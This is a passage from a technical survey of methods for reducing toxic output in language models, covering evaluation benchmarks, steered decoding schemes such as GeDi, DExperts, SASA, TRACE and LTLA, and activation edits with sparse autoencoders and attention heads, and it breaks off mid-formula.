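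Some papers add further checks. *CausalDetox* has GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of each output on a three-point scale, and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tests whether the detoxified model still performs well on other tasks. Output length is also worth checking. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, the smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest average toxicity of the multilingual models, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers suspect that it scored well because its text was short and low in quality.

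### A good score without the right token

All these measures describe complete continuations, and none records which token made a continuation toxic. A token-level method can therefore do well on the benchmark without finding that token.

Two detoxification methods might each stop a model from writing "The new referee is a complete clown". The first lowers the probability of "clown", and the model writes "a complete beginner" instead. The second has a poor scorer that treats "a" as the dangerous token, so it lowers the probability of "a", and the model writes "from Leeds". Both methods get full credit for removing the insult. But the second has also needlessly made harmless continuations such as "a former teacher" less likely, and this mistake would appear in the results only as a slight change in perplexity or diversity, if at all.

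A better score on whole texts is weak evidence that a method has located toxic tokens, because methods that don't look for them can also do well. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) compared several ways of matching a model's output to an individual user's tolerance for toxicity. Some steered tokens or logits during generation, some changed the prompt, and one chose among finished candidates. All of them reduced the mismatch, by 28 to 47 percent.

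Comparing a method with random interventions gives stronger evidence. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) makes this comparison for attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens. Its method, HeadPursuit, selects heads associated with an incomplete list of offensive words. Intervening on these heads in Mistral, an open model, reduced the number of toxic continuations, while intervening on random heads left the number unchanged or raised it, so the choice of heads mattered. A token-level study could make the same comparison by applying equally strong changes at random positions in the text. If toxicity fell just as far, the method's token scores would have contributed nothing to the reduction.

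Toxic and non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts differ in subject and style as well as in toxicity, so a method that separates them may be detecting the subject rather than the toxicity. To reduce this problem, *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) also uses the matched sentence pairs from ParaDetox.

### What other benchmarks add

RealToxicityPrompts has only short English openings, and its metrics don't measure whom the abuse targets. BOLD, by Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), tests whether a model treats groups differently. It contains 23,679 openings from Wikipedia that mention 43 groups, sorted by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A typical opening is "A flight nurse is a registered". Researchers compare the continuations for different groups with each other and with the original Wikipedia sentences. Besides toxicity, they measure sentiment, emotion and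 the use of gendered words. Before scoring, they replace names and group terms with neutral placeholders, because a classifier's reaction to a word such as "Islam" would otherwise be counted as bias in the model.

AttaQ tests harmfulness with questions that a model should decline to answer, many of them about crimes (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, 2023, *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*). The scorer evaluates each answer together with its question. For instance, a street address is harmless when the question is about a restaurant's location but may be harmful when it is about where a company's chief executive lives. The scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with scores for hate, abuse and profanity on the same answers, so a model could do very well on RealToxicityPrompts and badly on AttaQ.

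*ToxiGen* (2022) is mainly a test for classifiers. It contains more than 274,000 statements that a language model wrote about 13 minority groups. About half are toxic, and these express hostility without obvious abuse. In a study of a sample, people mistook 90.5 percent of the statements for human writing. A classifier that does badly on this dataset would also miss polite hostility in a model's continuations, making the model look safer than it is.

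*PolygloToxicityPrompts* extends the original design to 17 languages and longer texts. Its 425,000 prompts are halves of documents and average about 400 tokens, so they test whether a model starts generating abusive text after a long passage. Most prompts were originally written in their language. For nine languages in which the researchers found little toxic text, they added machine translations, which make up about a sixth of the dataset.

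Translation can change how toxic a prompt is. *Aya Model* (2024) translated non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and reported about 5 percent more toxic prompts in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other ten languages. If the researchers had not filtered out the toxic translations, a model might have seemed more toxic in German only because its German prompts were harsher.

For RTP-LX, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) had professional translators adapt about 1,000 of the original prompts into 28 languages and replace American references with local ones where necessary. They also added prompts that contain no profanity but could lead to answers that are offensive in a particular culture. A question about the role of a monarch, for example, is sensitive in Thailand. A list of toxic words in each language caught only 24 percent of the toxic prompts on average.

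De Wynter and colleagues used RTP-LX to test how well models judge toxicity. The models recognised insults and violence well but often missed bias and microaggressions. Other researchers use the prompts to test how toxic the models' own writing is, as *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* does in 17 languages.

### Which models do researchers test now?

Detoxification papers from 2026 still rely heavily on small, open and fairly old models.

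| Work | Models tested | Largest (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Yidou-Weng and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, Qwen2-VL | 2 billion |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium, GPT-J, two versions of Mistral | 7 billion |
| *Detoxification for LLM* | GPT-2 XL, OPT, Falcon, Llama 2 | 7 billion |
| *Where Does Toxicity Live?* | Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Phi-2, TinyLlama | 3 billion |

The newest models in the table date from 2024. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* gives one reason for choosing such models, which is that models without safety training write more toxic text when provoked and so leave more for a method to remove. It also notes that most of the earlier methods it compares were built around GPT-2 and never adapted by their developers to the other models it tests. Limited access is probably another reason, since steering needs a model's logits or internal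 activations and companies rarely give outsiders full access to either. A large improvement on GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence of how much the same method would improve a current chatbot, which starts with far less toxicity.

The choice of prompts also depends on older models. Gehman and colleagues labelled 1,225 prompts as challenging because each had drawn at least one extremely toxic continuation from every one of the five untreated models in their study. Singh and colleagues test on this subset, as does *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which adds about 1,500 English prompts from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. The subset makes differences between methods easier to see, but scores on it do not measure how often a model would be toxic in normal use, and prompts that drew toxic text from GPT-2 are not necessarily the hardest ones for newer models.

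Chat models raise a further difficulty, because they are trained to follow instructions and each RealToxicityPrompts prompt is only half a sentence. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones, runs about 1,200 toxic prompts under three different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. One only tells the model to continue the text, one asks for toxic text and one forbids it. A chat model's score therefore reflects both the model and its system prompt. The score may also differ from what users of a commercial product see. *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, for example, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with its safety settings switched off, so its results exclude any filter that a company places around the model.

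## How can a model be steered away from toxic tokens as it writes?

Nearly all methods of steered decoding change the next-token probabilities with the same formula:

p_new(v) = p(v) · exp(β · s(v, prefix)) / Z

A program can steer a model away from toxic tokens by adding β · s(v) to the logit of each token v before softmax. The score s(v) is low for tokens the developer wants to avoid, and β sets the strength of the steering. The new probability of v is p(v) · exp(β · s(v)) / Z, where p(v) is the model's own probability for v and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every token's score has no effect, so only the differences between scores matter.

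The exponential balances a high average score against staying close to the model's original probabilities. Specifically, the formula above gives the distribution that maximises the average score minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_new(v) · ln(p_new(v) / p(v)), which is the usual measure of the distance between the two distributions. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for its own score, and the same algebra works for any other. The result covers only the choice of a single token, and it takes the score as given, however bad that score is.

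The methods differ mainly in how they compute s. In the earlier invented example, "Our new manager is", the tokens "kind", "a" and "full" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and candidate scores of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50. If s is the natural logarithm of one minus the candidate score and β = 1, the program multiplies the three probabilities by 0.96, 0.80 and 0.50, which gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.10. Dividing these by their sum, 0.82, gives the second row of the table. The last column is the expected toxicity of the finished text if steering stops after this token.

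| β | "kind" | "a" | "full" | Expected toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | under 0.01 | 0.05 |

At β = 10, the probability of "full" is close to zero, but the probability of "a" has also dropped from 0.30 to 0.09, even though most continuations of "a" are harmless.

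### Scores that ignore the context

Word filtering is the crudest choice of s. It sets s to minus infinity for every word on a list and to 0 for everything else. It would do nothing in the example, because "kind", "a" and "full" are not on any list of bad words. When Gehman and colleagues filtered GPT-2's output, the effect was small for both toxic and harmless prompts. The share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 88 to 81 percent.

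They also tried vocabulary shifting, which replaces the list of banned tokens with a graded score. They used documents labelled toxic or non-toxic to learn how strongly each token in the vocabulary is associated with each class, then used these associations to raise the logits of non-toxic tokens, with the strength of the shift, β, set to 3. A token that is only slightly more common in toxic documents gets a slight penalty instead of a ban.

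The same team tested both methods on the same model with the same number of samples, so the results are comparable.

| GPT-2 with | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Word filtering | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
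| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Using graded scores helped a little on harmless prompts and hardly at all on toxic ones. Both methods score each token without considering its context, so "full" must get the same score after "the glass is" as after "our new manager is".

### Scores from trained guides

The obvious remedy is to let a second model compute s from the prefix. An ordinary classifier can do this, but it has to process the text once for every candidate token. GeDi, a method from 2020, avoids the repetition by using language models as the classifier. Weng and colleagues describe its guides as smaller language models that depend on the attribute, so that one set of probabilities describes non-toxic text and the other toxic text. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that a text is non-toxic. If the two classes are equally common,

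P(non-toxic | prefix, v) = P⁺(prefix, v) / (P⁺(prefix, v) + P⁻(prefix, v))

where P⁺ is the probability of the text under the non-toxic guide and P⁻ its probability under the toxic one. GeDi's s is the logarithm of this number. A language model outputs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, so one step of each guide is enough to score every candidate.

Suppose the two guides assign the same probability to "Our new manager is", and then the non-toxic guide assigns "full" a probability of 0.1 and the toxic guide assigns it 0.3. The probability that the text is non-toxic is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and s is ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39.

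DExperts also uses a non-toxic and a toxic model, which it calls the expert and the anti-expert, but it simply subtracts one model's logits from the other's:

s(v, prefix) = z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)

Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. For "full" it is ln(0.1 / 0.3) = −1.10.

GeDi and DExperts treat toxic tokens similarly but differ on safe ones. Suppose a token is 100 times as probable under the non-toxic model as under the toxic one, while a neutral token is equally probable under both. With β = 1, GeDi roughly doubles the first token's odds against the neutral one, because it weights tokens by a probability, which cannot exceed 1. DExperts multiplies those odds by 100, so it can strongly promote a token even if it makes little sense in the sentence.

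*DExperts* (2021) reports that running the extra models makes generation take two to three times as long as with the base model alone. On the researchers' hardware, a continuation of up to 20 tokens took between 0.19 and 0.33 seconds, depending on the size of the guides. GeDi was somewhat slower with guides of the same size.

Later methods avoid storing separate guides. DetoxiGen, from 2024, learns a short sequence of input vectors that makes the base model write toxic text, then steers away from the tokens those vectors make more probable. Self-Debiasing, as Ko and colleagues describe it, instead prompts the model with a description of the unwanted behaviour, such as "sexist" or "violent", and suppresses the tokens that are highly probable under that prompt. It needs no training, but it depends on how well the model associates the description with the behaviour.

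Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) again uses a separate scorer, a reward model trained to rate how well a text fits the desired attribute. Its rating of the prefix plus each candidate serves as s. The reward model processes text in one direction only, so the program can store its intermediate results for the prefix and reuse them at the next step.

MIL-Decoding, from 2023, gets its token scores from multiple instance learning, a way of training on groups of items when only the groups have labels. Each text is a group, and its tokens are the items. A network scores every token in its context and combines these scores into one for the whole text. Training adjusts the network until the combined scores match the labels. If "you are a silly man" is labelled toxic and "you are a kind man" is not, the network can fit both labels by giving "silly" a high score and "kind" a low one. While the language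 model writes, the network scores the possible next tokens, and MIL-Decoding lowers the probability of those with high scores.

Training on whole-text labels requires no marked spans, but the labels don't fully determine the token scores. For "our new manager is full of himself", the network could fit the label by assigning most of the toxicity to either "himself" or "full". Scoring "himself" higher is closer to what a human annotator would mark, but scoring "full" higher is more useful for steering, because by the time "himself" is a candidate, the model has already written "full of" and has few polite ways to finish.

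Weng and colleagues raise a related objection to trained guides such as GeDi. To judge a prefix correctly, a guide must implicitly predict how the text will continue, and training it to do so reliably is hard. The guide learns how prefixes continue from its own training texts, but the model being steered may continue them differently.

### Scores from the model's own hidden state

PPLM, an early steering method from 2020, changes the model's hidden states using a toxicity classifier that takes them as input. At each step, it calculates how small changes to the past and present hidden states would affect the classifier's output (the gradient). It then shifts the states in the direction that makes the text less toxic and recomputes the logits.

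We can work out s for PPLM, although PPLM never calculates it explicitly. The logits are ℓ = Wh, so shifting the final hidden state by Δh adds w_v · Δh to the logit of token v, where w_v is that token's row in W. Tokens whose rows point in the same direction as the shift become more probable.

PPLM is slow because it computes gradients at every token. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, and *DExperts* reports that PPLM takes about 100 times as much computation as either DExperts or GeDi. Activation steering avoids these per-token gradients by adding a fixed direction to the hidden state.

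Ko and colleagues' method, SASA, also uses the model's hidden state, but only to compute a score. They ran about two million human-rated comments from a Jigsaw dataset through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. They counted the roughly 1.4 million comments with a toxicity label of exactly 0 as non-toxic and the other 600,000 as toxic, including those with labels barely above 0.

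They then treated each group as a cloud of points with a normal distribution around its mean, μ₁ for non-toxic and μ₂ for toxic comments, and assumed that the two clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. Under these assumptions the best boundary between the groups is flat, and a formula gives it directly, without any training loop:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2,  b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

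For each candidate token, SASA adds the token to the prefix, computes the new hidden state g and measures its distance from the boundary:

margin(v) = w · (g(prefix, v) − b) / ‖w‖

A positive margin means the candidate is on the non-toxic side. SASA uses softmax to convert all the candidates' margins into numbers between 0 and 1, which it uses as s. In one example, an insulting prompt ends with "I wish you", and the model gives "die" a probability of 0.03 among about 20 other candidates. "Die" has the most negative margin, and SASA cuts its probability to 0.003.

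The margin is closer to a prefix score than to a forecast, since the boundary separates complete comments. SASA can penalise "full" only if the hidden state after "full" already resembles one at the end of an insult. This is possible because a model's hidden state also encodes what is likely to come next, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They ran both methods themselves and measured perplexity with a larger Llama 2 model. The rows below include the settings at which the two methods were closest in toxicity.

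| Prompts | Method | β | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | None | | 0.323 | 5.1 |
| Non-toxic | RAD | 500 | 0.143 | 6.4 |
| Non-toxic | SASA | 100 | 0.146 | 7.3 |
| Non-toxic | SASA | 500 | 0.101 | 7.6 |
| Challenging | None | | 0.870 | 5.3 |
| Challenging | RAD | 300 | 0.550 | 6.9 |
| Challenging | SASA | 100 | 0.528 | 7.0 |
| Challenging | RAD | 500 | 0.481 | 7.3 |
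| Challenging | SASA | 500 | 0.426 | 7.2 |

SASA's and RAD's scores are on different scales, so equal values of β do not mean equally strong steering. Ko and colleagues stress that SASA reaches lower toxicity than RAD at the same β, but it is fairer to compare toxicity at similar perplexity, and those results are mixed. On non-toxic prompts, RAD reaches the same toxicity with more fluent text. On challenging prompts, the two are about level at moderate strength, and SASA is ahead at the strongest setting. SASA's results are still good for a method that needs no second model.

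SASA worked better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. On the challenging prompts, it reduced expected maximum toxicity by 68 percent, from 0.727 to 0.234, compared with 51 percent for Llama 2. Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the hidden state more informative about toxicity. If so, this kind of steering should work better as models improve, although the experiment compares only two models, which also differ in age and size.

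On BOLD, Llama 2 without steering wrote toxic text more often for prompts about actresses (0.066) than for prompts about actors (0.031), and both SASA and RAD evened out the difference. On AttaQ, SASA reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.468 to 0.142, compared with 0.264 for RAD. However, the scores come from Perspective, which rates rudeness, so the AttaQ result does not show that the answers became less harmful.

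SASA requires a hidden state for each candidate, so it scores only the most probable tokens. On Llama 2, SASA raised the running time from 2.9 to 3.1 hours, while RAD took 5.6 hours. Ko and colleagues note that they ran RAD without its reuse of stored results, which is meant to make it fast.

### Looking ahead to likely continuations

TRACE and LTLA, two methods from overlapping teams, estimate the forecast directly. TRACE starts from Bayes' rule, which implies that a program can sample from the model on the condition that the finished text is non-toxic by multiplying each token's probability by N(v), the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic if token v comes next. In the common formula, s is ln N(v) and β is 1, as in the second row of the first table.

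If N were exact, steering every token this way would give each finished text its original probability times one minus its toxicity, divided by a constant, because the corrections at successive steps cancel out. In the example, "full of himself" has an original probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and a toxicity of 0.62, while "full of ideas" has an original probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a toxicity of 0.05. After steering, both have a probability of about 0.046. A score based only on the words so far does not give this result.

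There are too many continuations to compute N exactly, so TRACE estimates it with a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead of the language model. At each position, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. Each state has its own probabilities for the next token and the next state, and the future depends on the past only through the current state. Weng and colleagues fitted their main HMM to 10 million texts sampled from the language model.

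The other ingredient is the set of fixed token weights w(x), whose product estimates a text's probability of being non-toxic. Let B_t(z) be the expected product of the weights still to come if the HMM is in state z at position t. At the end of the text B is 1, and for earlier positions

B_t(z) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · [Σ_x P(x | z′) · w(x)] · B_{t+1}(z′)

The program works backwards from the last position once and stores the results. They do not depend on the prompt, so it can reuse them for every text. While the model writes, the program only has to update the probability of each hidden state and compute

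N(v) = (product of the weights so far, including v) × Σ_z P(z | prefix, v) · B_t(z)

Suppose an HMM has two states, one that mostly leads to harmless text (B = 0.98) and one that often leads to insults (B = 0.38). Suppose also that all the weights so far are 1. If "full" puts the HMM in the second state with probability 0.8, N is 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.50. If "a" does so with probability 0.3, N is 0.80. These values match those in the worked step at the start, but the program computed them without sampling any continuations.

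Weng and colleagues fit their classifier's weights to toxicity scores from an existing classifier by minimising the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and target probabilities that a text is non-toxic. This penalises errors more heavily on toxic texts, which are rare. If the new classifier predicts 0.5 when the target is 0.1, the error is (ln 0.1 − ln 0.5)² = 2.59. If the target is 0.9, the error is only 0.35.

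TRACE fits weights for a new attribute in about ten seconds, without changing the HMM. It can also combine attributes by multiplying their weights. In one test, it made GPT-2 Large more political and less toxic at the same time, with about the same effect on each attribute as when controlling it alone. Steering makes generation take about 10 percent longer.

On Gemma, an open model with 2 billion parameters, TRACE reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.189 and raised perplexity from 15.8 to 17.7. Toxicity was nearly as low, at 0.195, when the HMM was fitted to 1 million texts instead of 10 million.

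The weak point is that the HMM retains little information about the prefix. Yidou-Weng and colleagues illustrate this with the prefixes "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". A good language model should give "season" or "game" a higher probability after the first, but a standard HMM gives nearly the same predictions for both. They also prove that the information an HMM carries over from the prefix is at most the logarithm of its number of states, because everything it uses to predict the rest must pass through the current hidden state. With 4,096 states, a typical number in their experiments, the limit is 12 bits.

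LTLA keeps the HMM for looking ahead but uses the language model to summarise the past. A small trained layer takes the language model's hidden state and predicts the probability of each HMM state. This layer runs once per step, and a single HMM update then scores all the candidates without running the language model on each one. The stored backward results remain valid because the HMM does not change with the prefix. The 12-bit limit still applies, but using the language model makes those 12 bits more informative. LTLA's perplexity on the language model's continuations was 10 to 15 percent lower than that of a standard HMM, and 60 percent lower for the next token.

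LTLA lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152 and added 14 percent to the generation time. TRACE with a standard HMM had reached 0.163 at the same perplexity, so LTLA's better summary of the prefix improved detoxification only slightly. This may be because LTLA still uses fixed token weights, which ignore negation no matter how well it predicts the continuation.

LTLA also reduced toxicity in longer texts. In 1,000-token continuations, with a 128-token lookahead, it cut expected maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 with almost no change in perplexity. In a model that writes captions for hateful memes, LTLA lowered maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while a prompt telling the model to avoid offensive language lowered it to 0.224. But LTLA also raised the captioning model's perplexity from 2.4 to 3.6.

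Weng and colleagues took most of their figures for GeDi, DExperts, PPLM and other competing methods from earlier publications, so those figures cannot show which method is best.

### Does steering damage the text?

A common objection to steering is that suppressing tokens makes the text worse. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since any β above zero moves the model away from what it would otherwise have written. TRACE has a setting that sharpens the difference between safe and risky candidates. On GPT-2 Large, turning it on reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.187 to 0.163 but raised perplexity from 27.5 to 29.8.

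Banning words outright can do much more damage. Ko and colleagues combined SASA at its strongest setting with a filter of 403 banned words. On the challenging prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. This is probably because the model sometimes puts nearly all its probability on banned words. If they hold 0.9 of the probability, banning them makes every other word ten times as likely, including words that hardly fit the sentence.

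Contrasting two models can have a similar effect without any ban. Suppose the word "lamp" has a probability of only 0.0001 after "Our new manager is", but the non-toxic guide assigns it 1,000 times the probability that the toxic guide does. Ratios this large can easily arise by accident among rare tokens, because both guides have little data on them. With β = 1, DExperts would multiply 0.0001 by 1,000 and get 0.1, before dividing by Z. For "full", it would get 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07. The model would then be more likely to write "lamp" than "full".

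Candidate truncation removes implausible tokens before the guides' scores are applied, so the guides can't promote them. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts one language model's logits from another's, usually does this with a rule described in *Detoxification for LLM* (April 2026). The program keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and "kind" leads with 0.5, the cut-off is 0.05. "Kind", "a" and "full" stay, but "lamp" is removed, however highly the guides score it. RAD and SASA similarly adjust only the most probable tokens, which also saves time.

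Truncation cannot help when all the plausible candidates are toxic. After "he is a complete and utter", the likely next words are "idiot", "fool" and a few similar words. The program must then output either an insult or a word that does not fit. The best time to intervene was several tokens earlier, which is a reason to use scores that account for the toxicity of the text likely to follow each token.

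*Detoxification for LLM* proposes a gentler form of contrast, soft contrastive decoding. A small model that has learned from hate speech serves as the toxic model. At each step, the program measures how far its probabilities differ from the base model's and turns this difference, δ, into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The strength, α, also sets how many tokens to change. The program selects the tokens that the toxic model scores highest relative to the base model, up to α times the size of the vocabulary, within fixed limits. It subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit from each selected token's logit and leaves the others unchanged. In the common formula, β varies from step to step, and s is zero for every unselected token. If δ is 0.25, α is 0.18. When the two models' predictions are similar, α is close to zero and the base model writes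 almost as usual.

The size of the penalty is a poor guide to how toxic a token is, because it uses the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. A selected token with a logit of −8 is penalized four times as much as one with a logit of 2, even though the toxic model assigns the second a far higher probability. The method therefore relies on the selection step to find the right tokens.

To test the method on training data, the researchers had a 3-billion-parameter language model rewrite a hate-speech dataset. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rewritten dataset and measured the toxicity of its continuations with Detoxify, an open classifier.

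| Text used to train GPT-2 XL | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | 0.54 | 17.5 | 0.43 |
| Rewritten with a prompt only | 0.48 | 15.8 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten with a prompt and soft contrastive decoding | 0.27 | 15.9 | 0.28 |
| Rewritten with the full pipeline | 0.20 | 21.5 | 0.22 |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows. Soft contrastive decoding nearly halved the remaining toxicity at almost the same perplexity, with slightly less varied text. Its rewrites were as close in meaning to the originals as those made with the prompt alone. For a category of hate left out of the rewriting data, toxicity fell less, from 0.43 to 0.30. The full pipeline, which also tries several temperatures and picks the best rewrite, achieved the lowest toxicity, but perplexity rose by more than a third and diversity fell further.

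These results show that strong suppression does not necessarily make rewritten text less fluent, at least as measured by the model trained on it. They are weaker evidence about live answers, which the researchers did not steer. The benefit also depended on the size of the rewriting model. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, adding the toxic model made the rewrites worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the contrast had almost no effect on toxicity and slightly reduced text quality.

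## Can the model itself be changed so that it seldom proposes toxic tokens?

Steered decoding corrects a model's next-token probabilities after the model has computed them. A developer can instead try to make the model itself compute low probabilities for toxic tokens. One way is to alter its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, while it generates text. The other is to train it differently, for example by controlling which tokens it learns to predict.

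### Subtracting a toxicity feature

After each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, x, for every token it has read. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts x into a much longer list of features, h, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

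h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here σ sets low values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to x. If a feature is active mainly on insults, subtracting its direction from x should make insults less likely.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with autoencoders that other researchers had trained. To find toxicity features, they ran a sequence of profane and derogatory words through each model and listed the features active on the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer.

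Their simplest edit, ablation, sets a toxicity feature to zero. Steering goes further and subtracts the feature's direction v, multiplied by a factor α:

x_new = x − α · v

The factor is the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data times a chosen strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Goyal and colleagues compared three levels of steering:

- Constant steering changes every token.
- Per-input steering also changes every token, but only if the feature passes a threshold somewhere in the text.
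- Per-token steering changes only the tokens on which the feature passes the threshold.

The threshold is a tenth of the highest activation. Suppose the highest activation is 40 and the strength is 0.5, so α is 20 and the threshold is 4. Suppose also that in "you silly man", the feature has an activation of 0 on "you", 22 on "silly" and 6 on "man". Constant and per-input steering subtract 20 · v from all three tokens, while per-token steering changes only "silly" and "man". On a text without insults, only constant steering would have any effect.

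Steering can overshoot. On "man", it takes the feature from 6 to about −14, a value the autoencoder never produces, whereas ablation stops at zero. This makes steering stronger than ablation but more likely to damage the text.

Per-token steering also has a timing problem. The activations at one token determine the prediction of the next, so a change at "silly" can only affect the words after it. Steering could prevent "silly" itself only if the feature were already active at "you". Goyal and colleagues found their features by running toxic words through the model, which favours features that are active on those words over features that are active just before them.

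They tested the edits on the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, scored the continuations with Detoxify, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 250 outputs. Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma, less than preference training did. Constant steering at a layer near the middle of GPT-2 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but nearly all the text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the low toxicity is of little use.

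Gemma did much better. Its toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, and its text stayed about as fluent as before. Gemma is larger than GPT-2, and its autoencoder has a different design. Goyal and colleagues could not tell which of these differences explained the better result.

Conditional steering harmed GPT-2's fluency less but also removed less toxicity. On GPT-2, per-token steering left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering did, perhaps because of the timing problem. On Gemma, it was the best conditional method at one layer but worse than per-input steering at the other.

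Scores on seven standard benchmarks barely changed, even for GPT-2 at a strength of 2.5. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge and had trouble only with choosing replacement words. But these benchmarks mostly have a model choose among given answers, so a model can score well on them even if it can't write a sentence.

Steering worked less well with a larger autoencoder. Gemma's toxicity was 0.062 higher on average with 65,000 features than with 16,000, because one broad toxicity feature had split into several narrow ones and subtracting only one left the others in place. Subtracting a combination of them reduced the gap to 0.01.

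Goyal and colleagues also asked the chat version of Gemma about the history of swearwords and why slurs are harmful. With per-token steering, the model gave much the same explanations but censored or garbled some mentions of the words. They call this the ideal outcome, but it also suggests that the features respond to the words even when nobody is insulting anyone, which is the main weakness of a word list.

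### Choosing layers and attention heads

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, use a model's internal layers without editing them. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into next-token probabilities, but the same output matrix can convert the hidden state after any layer. Each layer then has its own prediction of the next token, and DSCD compares several of them:

- The toxic layer is the one where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe text differ most.
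- The safety layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the toxic layer's.
- The hallucination layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

DSCD chooses the safety and hallucination layers separately for each token but uses one toxic layer for the whole text, so Dong and colleagues' description of it as locating toxic regions token by token is only partly true. A faster version uses one fixed toxic layer for each model.

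From the three predictions, DSCD calculates a toxic score for each token, q_B = q_hallucination − q_safety + q_toxic, and divides the final layer's probability by it:

p_new(v) = q_final(v) / (q_B(v) · Z)

This is the usual steered decoding formula with s = −ln q_B and β = 1. As in contrastive decoding, candidate truncation first removes implausible tokens. The table reuses "Our new manager is", with invented predictions for each layer.

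| Token | Final | Hallucination | Safety | Toxic | q_B | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kind" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| "a" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| "full" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The method works here because the safety layer happens to favor "kind". The selection rule tests only whether the layer's predictions differ from the toxic layer's, not whether they are safe, and an early layer's predictions might differ simply because they are still poor. The score q_B can also be negative, in which case the formula needs an extra rule.

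On SafeEdit, a test made of harmful requests, DSCD raised Qwen2 7B's average share of safe answers from 42 to 58 percent, but lowered it from 76 to 70 percent when the harmful questions came without an attack prompt. For the chat version of Llama 2, DSCD raised the average from 58 to 66 percent, while DINM, which edits the weights of the toxic layer, reached 95 percent. These tests measure whether an answer is safe, so they provide little evidence about rude wording.

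*CausalDetox* (April 2026) edits the outputs of selected attention heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a simple classifier on each head's output and edits the heads that best distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. But a head can be a good predictor merely because it responds to a topic that often attracts abuse. CausalDetox therefore ranks heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

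PNS = P(the text is toxic with the feature present, and would not be toxic without it)

Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so the researchers estimate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from one head's output and from a 32-number summary of what all the heads have in common, such as topic and style. A head ranks high if its output still helps predict toxicity after controlling for this summary. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking may be wrong if the summary misses a common cause.

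For each selected head, CausalDetox adds a fixed shift to the output z:

z_new = z + α · σ · v

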